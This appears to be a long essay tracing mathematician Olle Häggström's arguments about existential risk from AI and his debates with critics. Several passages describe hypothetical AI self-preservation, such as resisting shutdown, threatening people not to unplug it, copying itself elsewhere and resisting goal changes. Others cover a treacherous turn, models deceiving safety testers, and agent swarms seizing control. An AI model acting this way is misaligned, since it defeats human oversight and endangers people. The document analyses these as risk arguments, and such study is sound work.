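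The story has a gap, because zero is the best result only if the computer cannot make anyone happier. A machine able to kill every sentient being could probably also create happy ones and achieve a positive total. Even then, humanity might not survive. Häggström later discussed Bostrom's idea of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and second. Human brains produce far less, so a machine designed to maximize total pleasure could increase it by turning their atoms into hedonium.

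### Objections to the book

*New Scientist* reviewed the book favourably but questioned its treatment of extraterrestrials. Häggström had called attempts to contact them "inexcusably reckless", and the reviewer asked what would happen if the extraterrestrials' advice could have saved humanity from some other danger. The philosopher Lars Bergström wrote the most searching review, *Here Be Dragons* (2016), in the journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*. He thought the book well written and thought-provoking but disputed its philosophy.

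Bergström began with Häggström's argument that computers could have feelings. Häggström had reasoned that if a good friend turned out to have a computer in place of a brain, he would probably still believe that the friend was conscious. Bergström suspected that he himself would conclude that the friend had been an artificial zombie all along, but he added that neither man's guess about his own reaction proved much.

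Bergström doubted that a clever AI must escape human control, since a prisoner can be far more intelligent than the guard. Häggström had suggested that a superintelligence could threaten people with terrible punishments to stop them from unplugging it. Bergström replied that it could not carry out the threats once unplugged. This is true of a machine confined to one computer, but not if the machine has already copied itself elsewhere, which is one of the first things Häggström expected it to do.

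Bergström also thought that a robot has no real initiative and only obeys its program. He asked whether the chess computer Deep Blue could ever think of poisoning Garry Kasparov's coffee, and whether a machine could be more creative than Kurt Gödel or Albert Einstein. OpenAI's mathematical proofs of October 2026 make it hard to maintain that machines cannot find new ways to reach a goal. A machine that only obeys can still be dangerous, as the happiness machine is when it follows its instruction exactly. Bergström conceded that he could not rule out a robot running amok.

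Bergström's strongest objection was about values. Häggström assumed in the book that humanity ought to survive, yet he did not believe in objective moral truths and saw no empirical evidence for them. Bergström pointed out that Häggström also accepted Hume's law, the principle that moral conclusions do not follow from facts alone, and so should not have expected such evidence. He also asked whether Häggström had empirical evidence for objective truths in mathematics. He added that a hedonist ought to be delighted if happier robots replaced humanity.

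Häggström responded on his blog on 13 April 2016, defending his view of consciousness. Bergström had also cited the book's admission that most experts considered an intelligence explosion unrealistic. Häggström answered that most of these experts, in computer science, mathematics and physics, had never thought seriously about the question.

Debunking Denialism, the blog that had attacked his defence of significance tests, ran a hostile series called *Harbingers of Doom* (2016). It opened with the history of the book's title, a phrase known from only two old globes. The second part disputed his claim that doctors increasingly diagnose mere shyness as social anxiety disorder, for which he had cited only one reference. In the third part, on AI, the blog praised his account of infinite sets and of Alan Turing's work on computation, but accused him of contradicting himself about Moore's law, the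 observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Häggström had called it "curve-fitting" and later used it as evidence that the study of an intelligence explosion is scientific. The two positions are compatible, since a trend can be evidence without being a law of nature, but that evidence weakens the further ahead one projects the trend.

The blogger also ridiculed Bostrom's best-known example, in which a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He wrote that no competent programmer would let such a process run without limit, and that a daily quota would prevent the disaster. But a quota helps less than it seems to, because a machine that can never be quite certain it has met its quota always has a reason to check again and to acquire more resources for checking. In the comments, the blogger admitted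 that this would be by far the weakest part of the series because he did not know the field well. A year earlier, according to Debunking Denialism's *New Nature Methods Paper Argues that P Values Should be Discarded* (2015), Häggström had dismissed one of the blog's posts on significance tests as a "self-parody".

### What would a superintelligent machine want?

Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, wrote that academics then ignored the matter almost entirely for half a century. If machines did take control, everything would depend on what they were trying to achieve. Häggström thought only one real theory addressed this question, and he named it after the two people who developed it, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom.

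The theory distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with the final ones. Its first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Its second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. In *Superintelligence review*, Häggström (2014) used survival as his example. A switched-off machine can do nothing for its final goal, whatever that is, so almost any machine has a reason to avoid being switched off. For similar reasons, it will seek more computing power and other resources, and will resist changes to its final goal.

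This was his answer to the common objection that only evolution produces a will to survive and dominate. In 2014 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". On a panel with Häggström in Brussels in 2017, Pinker said that people could avoid a paperclip catastrophe by not building "such stupid systems". In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) complained that Pinker had repeated the error minutes after hearing it explained. The happiness machine is a better reply to Pinker's advice than the paperclip example, because its goal does not sound stupid.

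In June 2015 Häggström himself wrote that he was "not 100% convinced" by the theory, in a post about what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak and strikes once nobody can stop it. The philosopher John Danaher had compared believers in this scenario to theologians who hold that apparent evils may serve some good beyond human understanding. In both cases, appearances no longer count as evidence. Häggström at first thought the comparison unfair, since the treacherous turn concerns machines that do not exist yet. Then he read Danaher's rejoinder that a machine able to hide its intelligence might already exist. He found this "highly worrying" and admitted that he did not know what to make of it.

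He could test the theory on specialists in the autumn of 2017, when researchers from many disciplines spent two months in Gothenburg in a programme on existential risk. Sandberg was its scientific leader and Häggström the chief local organiser. In *Existential risk in Gothenburg* (2017), Sandberg wrote that he was there thanks to Häggström, and described seminars on subjects from the moral weight of future people to whether schools should teach existential risk. Häggström and Rhodes's *Guest editorial* (2019) introduced ten papers from the programme for the journal *Foresight*. One examined islands as refuges after a global catastrophe, and another examined ways to feed survivors if smoke or dust blocked the sun.

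Häggström's own contribution was *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. He wrote in its introduction that the two theses were not "written in stone", and that he wanted to show where they needed more work. He discussed the difficulties in a podcast interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019). One difficulty is that a final goal can refer to the machine itself. For example, a machine whose final goal is to be no cleverer than a dog cannot stay superintelligent for long if it succeeds. Other goals may be incoherent, such as saving as many souls as possible in a world without souls. He also asked whether objective moral truths would undermine the orthogonality thesis, and whether final and instrumental goals are as distinct as the theory requires. Debunking Denialism had raised the last question in 2016, and Bergström had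 doubted that people have final goals at all.

In 2020, Häggström wrote another paper with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They argued that an AI surrounded by other agents may gain by rewriting its own final goal, because a different goal can make its promises and threats more credible. In fierce competition, many AIs might end up with nearly the same goal. This contradicts a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence has no influence on goals. The three wrote that their argument did not weaken the case for worrying about AI, since the goal that competition favors need not be good for people.

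### The exchange with Müller and Cannon

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticised the basic argument for existential risk from AI. As they stated it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They objected that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise, the ability to match or exceed people in every relevant field, but instrumental intelligence in the second, skill at achieving whatever one wants. They argued that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior at ethics, and would realise that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips. They tentatively concluded that using one meaning throughout could not repair the argument.

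In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could not think of any kind of reasoning that serves no goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker could ask itself whether preserving ecosystems would be a better aim, but it could only judge "better" by the goal it already has. It would work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its old goal.

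Müller and Cannon had anticipated something like this, and imagined a superintelligence that wants only to win at Go. They said that believers in the risk readily suppose it would think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They asked why it should never also think that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström answered that it could consider this idea but would reject it as false, as it would the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false statements. If an agent values only winning at Go, killing all humans has a utility of exactly zero when it doesn't affect the agent's results.

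He allowed for exceptions of the kind he had studied with Miller and Yampolskiy. In one example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to make preserving ecosystems its final goal. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as large as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The paperclip maker therefore changes its goal, because obeying leads to more paperclips. Häggström noted that this reasoning holds under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently fails under functional decision theory, a newer, disputed theory designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

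His reply was weakest where he relied on definition. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why a supremely intelligent machine could not abandon its goal of making paperclips. Häggström had answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal; its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. On this reasoning, no apparent change of goal could count against the theory. Häggström conceded that the answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what he was defending.

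He made this concession when he turned to moral realism, the view that some things are objectively right or wrong. For moral realism to save humanity from the paperclip maker, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and discovering it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Häggström called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He was sceptical of it but could not rule it out, and he accepted that it would defeat most of his argument. Even then, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival. If that morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine might have a duty to turn people into hedonium.

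Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström that a superintelligent machine's final goal might drift towards one of several end points, rather than staying as its designers set it or always arriving at the same morality. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems' goals fit human values, would then mean finding out which end points are good for people and starting the machine close enough to one of those.

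Häggström concluded that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk but does not reduce it to zero, so the argument stands. He knew that this establishes very little by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 12% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Giving the Tall Order a probability of 25% then leaves a risk of 9%, while giving it 99% leaves a risk of 0.12%, which is still above zero. In a footnote, he said he did not mean a tiny risk. His own probability for an existential catastrophe related to AI in the next hundred years was "in the same ballpark" as the 10% that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had given in *The Precipice* (2020). That estimate does not follow from the arguments in the dispute with Müller and Cannon. For his reasons, he referred readers to a book he had published in the same year.

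### *Tänkande maskiner*

That book was *Tänkande maskiner: Den artificiella intelligensens genombrott* ("Thinking Machines: The Breakthrough of Artificial Intelligence"). When he wrote *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström did not know which technology would prove most important, and he thought the great change from AI was probably decades away. The new book deals only with AI. It gives Swedish readers his full case for taking the risk of catastrophe seriously, and it includes the exchange with Lindenfors and the paperclip mountain.

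In July 2021 Häggström responded to sceptics who argued that machines so lacking in common sense must be very far from general intelligence, which made the danger seem remote. They cited absurd failures, such as a camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed a linesman's bald head. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, Häggström (2021) replied that people use "common sense" for whatever humans still do better than AI. Examples of its absence will therefore be available until the day machines surpass people at everything, so they cannot show how far off that day is.

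He also doubted that AI would need every human ability before it could take power. Researchers had built a program that was better than people at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze, although it had apparently never learned that a box in a corner is stuck for good. World politics is very different from a maze with fixed rules, and Häggström claimed only that nobody had shown why AI could not surpass people there too while lacking some human abilities. He thought language was the ability most worth watching, since people exert much of their control over the world through words. OpenAI had recently made its language model GPT-3 far more capable than GPT-2 simply by making it bigger. He wrote that nobody knew how far this could go, and that it was legitimate to ask whether still larger models might be all AI needed to surpass humans in controlling the world.

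## Shorter timelines and public warnings since 2023

Häggström had believed that the great change from AI was decades away, but he writes in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* that his timelines (estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level, here usually superintelligence) began to shrink around 2019. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and "finally realized the need to take seriously timelines measured in years, not decades". He now considers the chapter on AI in *Here Be Dragons* very much out of date, and refers readers to his February 2025 essay, *Our AI Future and the Need to Stop the Bear*.

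Häggström has mostly taken short timelines seriously without going as far as believing in them. Meanwhile, the dates he discusses have moved closer.

### The Lund lecture

In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a lecture at a symposium in Lund on 13 May 2025, Häggström (2025) called the handling of AI the largest and most urgent of humanity's fateful questions, ahead of climate change. He cited a recent study in *Nature* in which doctors who could consult an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone. He also described a form of chess, played from 1998, in which humans could consult a program. Interest in it collapsed in the late 2010s, when the human contribution had become irrelevant. He argued that if this happens across society, competition will drive out the firms that keep people involved, and humans could lose control of the future gradually, without any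 machine rebelling.

He then turned to a faster route. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had measured how long a human expert needs to complete the software tasks that AI could do. That time had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months on average. Häggström said extending the curve by two or three years gave dramatic results. He warned that such curve-fitting is very uncertain, and added that progress since 2024 seemed to be faster still.

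His account of what might follow relied on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four other researchers had published that April. In the scenario, AI becomes as good as the best humans at developing AI in 2027. The leading companies put hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work and reach superintelligence within months. The scenario splits into two versions late that year. Humanity is extinct by 2030 in one and fares much better in the other.

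The outcome would depend on AI alignment, for which nobody had a convincing plan. Häggström quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1960 that people must make sure the purpose they build into a machine is the one they really want. Häggström wanted an emergency brake on the most powerful systems to give alignment research time to catch up. He acknowledged that rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, made this difficult. He did not say how powerful a system would have to be before the brake applied, or who would enforce it.

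At one doubling every seven months, Häggström's extrapolation implied about 2.7 doublings in the 19 months from the lecture to December 2026, which would turn one hour into about six and a half. On 20 November METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, and that the length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, one hour grows to about 39 hours in 19 months. The seven-month trend gives only about a sixth of that length, so Häggström's remark about faster progress since 2024 was correct.

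Two details limit the comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mainly measures the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, so a model with a one-week horizon should fail about half of all week-long tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about METR's first revision of 2026, also reports that the organisation added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, and that its estimate of the pace rose sharply. The new tasks may explain some of the gap between six and a half hours and forty, but hardly most of it.

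### "It only predicts the next word"

Häggström knew that several people in the Lund audience thought AI had no intelligence. He addressed two common reasons for this view: that language models only predict the next word in internet text, and that their neural networks only multiply matrices. He said both reasons assume that a whole made of simple parts cannot have complex properties. On that assumption, he argued, Einstein could not have been intelligent, because his brain consisted of atoms that have no intelligence.

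This refutes the argument from the simplicity of the parts. It does not show that language models are intelligent, since a stone consists of atoms too. The example also does not address another version of the objection, that a system trained to imitate what people write might never become better than the people who wrote it. A better answer to that version is that good prediction can require understanding. To predict what follows "the product of 317 and 48 is", a model has to do the multiplication or have seen it before. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions, so the models are no longer tied to what people have written, and OpenAI's mathematical proofs of 2026 go well beyond imitation.

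He also returned to his 2021 argument about AI's silly mistakes and asked everyone in the room who had never said anything stupid to raise a hand. He admitted that he had overused the term "artificial general intelligence", which encourages people to wait until machines can do everything. He still considered language important, but now thought that programming skill might matter even more.

### How much risk to accept

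Three months later, Häggström (2025) turned to the ethics of the companies' decisions in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5 but, unlike the driver, was not asking the people he might put at risk.

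The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström declined to give his, but said it was far below the current risk, which he judged to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". In 2021 he had put the risk at around 10%. He offered no calculation for the new figure and argued that AI developers should have to show that the risk is small.

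He also warned against applying such a limit to each product separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk, he wrote, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. The exact number is 35, because 0.98 to the 35th power is about 0.49. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger depends mainly on something the models share, such as how hard alignment is, the risks overlap and the total grows more slowly.

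Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Häggström objected that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use, and that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers. The results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive, which is part of what the tests should establish. He concluded that the procedure is largely circular and "strictly speaking, useless". That goes too far, because although a model that hides an ability can make a reassuring result worthless, a test that reveals a dangerous ability is still valid evidence of it.

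He asked for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. He did not think that everyone affected could give informed consent in the medical sense, since requiring it would give each of eight billion people a veto.

### The newsletter and the case for a moratorium

Häggström started the newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity* on 7 November 2025 to reach new readers, mainly outside Sweden. In its spring 2026 posts, he wrote about existential risk, AI consciousness, the future of mathematics and Pope Leo XIV's concerns about AI.

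In May, Häggström set out three ways humanity might avoid catastrophe in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*: a technical obstacle stops progress before AI can overpower people, alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, or a moratorium halts the race towards superintelligence. He found all three plausible and allowed that they could combine. But he argued that people who oppose a moratorium are betting on an obstacle or on easy alignment, and should say how likely they think these are.

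The demand is harder to meet than it may seem. Suppose that an obstacle and easy alignment are equally probable and independent, and that catastrophe follows if neither occurs. If each has a probability of 50%, the risk without a moratorium is 25%. For the risk to fall to Aaronson's 2%, each would need a probability of about 86%. An opponent could still, for instance, deny that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity, or argue that a moratorium has serious dangers of its own.

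Häggström complained in the same post that critics, including professors of science and engineering, treated him as a prophet who says that everyone will die. He believed there was a real risk of extinction by the early 2030s or sooner, but did not claim that it would happen. He also thought that even if somebody solved alignment, companies should wait until people had decided democratically whether they wanted a world in which machines can do everything for them.

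In a June 2024 talk, Häggström (2024) asked whether excessive optimism about AI is worse than excessive pessimism. Optimism may lead decision-makers to press on with unsafe technology, while pessimism may lead people to give up. He encountered a similar resignation in Adam Cwejman, political editor of the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*, who listed the political and commercial obstacles to slowing down and concluded that the outcome was already decided. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström (2026) replied that the obstacles exist but that nobody has yet tried to overcome them. He called on legislators to intervene and noted that people can still choose not to build superintelligence because it does not exist yet.

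### Months rather than years

In early November 2026, METR reported that AI was almost doubling the pace of research progress at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic had redacted much of the report. Häggström (2026) responded on 11 November, in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, that humanity was in very deep trouble unless it pulled the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately".

Häggström relied heavily on a calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasts. About a year's worth of progress had taken AI from having a modest effect on research to doubling the speed of research. At double speed, the same amount of progress takes six months and doubles the speed again. The next doubling takes three months, and the one after that six weeks. The sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … comes to 12 months, so capabilities would in theory become infinite within a year. Cotra called the calculation naive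 and expected progress to eventually hit a ceiling very far above present AI.

The result assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of progress. If each requires 50% more than the one before, because the easy improvements come first, the next doubling takes nine months and the whole series adds up to three years. If each requires twice as much, every doubling takes a year and the explosion never happens, although progress still accelerates. One report on one company is not enough evidence to determine which of these is closest to the truth.

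Häggström also quoted Buck Shlegeris, the head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Kokotajlo's group had written that events were running several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers had thought too fast. But Cotra, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo's group were all reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings.

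Häggström wrote that he was shortening his timelines again and that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years". On 17 November, he repeated this in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) and cited as further support a podcast interview with Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Christiano thought it plausible that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take control of the company that built it, copy itself across the internet and overthrow the US government. He stressed that the timing was highly uncertain. Because thieves could also steal models and algorithms from the leading companies, Christiano wanted them to pause some kinds of algorithmic research until their security was much better.

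Häggström's own statement is hard to test because he gave no probability and did not say what would count as monumentally transformative. The task lengths he had cited in Lund could at least be compared with newer figures 19 months later.

METR's other findings from that autumn were less dramatic. In September, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so models' weak judgement could slow the feedback loop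 that Cotra described, though their judgement could also improve quickly, as their programming did.

### A philosopher's objection

In a video for the Institute for Futures Studies, where she and Häggström are both affiliated, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called claims that AI will probably become smarter than humans by 2030 "completely baseless". She said these claims depend on recursive self-improvement, but nobody can specify the operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than people. Anyone who could, she argued, would already have built it. She concluded that there was no rational basis for concern.

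In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replied on 7 November that she had used only one fact about superhuman AI, that it does not exist yet. Her argument would therefore rule out concern about any technology that nobody has invented. By the same reasoning, economists could not forecast growth, which depends largely on new technology, and President Roosevelt would have had no reason in August 1939 to heed the letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned him about atomic weapons. Häggström added that waiting to see what happens has served humanity well because inventors can learn from one another's fatal accidents, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

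The reply defeats her general argument but does not settle the date. Hattiangadi could accept that uninvented technologies sometimes deserve concern and still deny that there is good evidence for 2030. The nuclear example could even support her position. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day, but by the time Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, physicists had already split uranium in the laboratory. The question is whether today's evidence about AI is more like that of 1933 or 1939. Häggström did not try to settle this in his post, and referred readers to technical studies of self-improvement.

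Her premise about operations has another weakness. Engineers could not have written down the operations a language model uses to translate a poem or prove a theorem, but they still built models that do both, because training finds the operations. People may therefore not need to know in advance how a smarter machine would work in order to build one.

### Three mathematicians at the top of a survey

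By then Häggström had become a prominent figure in the Scandinavian debate. On 6 November the Norwegian weekly *Morgenbladet* devoted six pages to him, under a headline accusing the AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity (Häggström 2026, *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*). Five days later the Swedish daily *Svenska Dagbladet* published answers from about 50 researchers whom its reporter Henning Eklund had asked for their P(doom). Eklund defined this as the probability that advanced AI will, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future.

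The three highest figures came from mathematicians at Chalmers: Häggström, Johan Wästlund and Torbjörn Lundh. Eklund asked them why, and Häggström (2026) published their replies in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra*. His own reply was about computer scientists. AI research went through two deep slumps, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, which people later blamed on extravagant promises. Häggström thought these "AI winters" had left a taboo, strongest in computer science departments, against discussing AI more advanced than what already exists. In his view, researchers who obey the taboo easily come to assume that progress is about to stop, which makes the risk look negligible. He called his evidence anecdotal.

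Wästlund credited a mathematical way of thinking. As a schoolboy in the 1980s he had written a short program that played five-in-a-row. Without looking ahead, it scored each empty square by how far a move there would help its own row or block the opponent's, then took the square with the highest score. The program surprised him and his classmates, who had thought the game required planning and a will to win. He concluded that people underestimate what simple computations can do until they have seen it. He also admitted that the three colleagues might have influenced one another, although they seldom met in the coffee room.

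Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If exactly 50 people answered and these three were the only Chalmers mathematicians among them, a random ranking would put them in the top three once in 19,600 times. But Eklund noticed the pattern only after seeing the answers, and he might equally have noticed three philosophers or three people from Uppsala. The three have also known one another for years, so their answers are not independent. Häggström had warned psychologists about such patterns in 2017. Influence among colleagues would be enough to explain this one. Neither Häggström's theory nor Wästlund's helps determine whose estimates are right.

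At the other extreme, Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University put the risk at zero because nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately get round safety measures, hide their intentions or act in ways humans cannot control. Häggström called this a bizarre thing to say given what had emerged about an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some four months earlier. He added that even if nobody had shown it, it would not follow that the risk is zero. He compared this to football: if nobody has clearly shown that IFK Göteborg can beat Hammarby late in the season, the probability that they will win on Monday is still not zero.

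He was right about the logic, because missing evidence can justify a low probability, but someone whose probability is exactly zero could never raise it, whatever happened before 2050. Papapetrou may have meant only that the risk was too small to put a figure on. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) mocked the practice of giving such probabilities as making up a number to avoid keeping track of many complications. Eklund's definition at least gave his respondents the same event and deadline, which most exchanges of such numbers lack.

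Other mathematicians have become interested in the subject without arriving at high estimates. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematicians' training suits them to contribute, but he was far too uncertain about the risk to argue for any particular position. Until recently, he had worried more about the climate.
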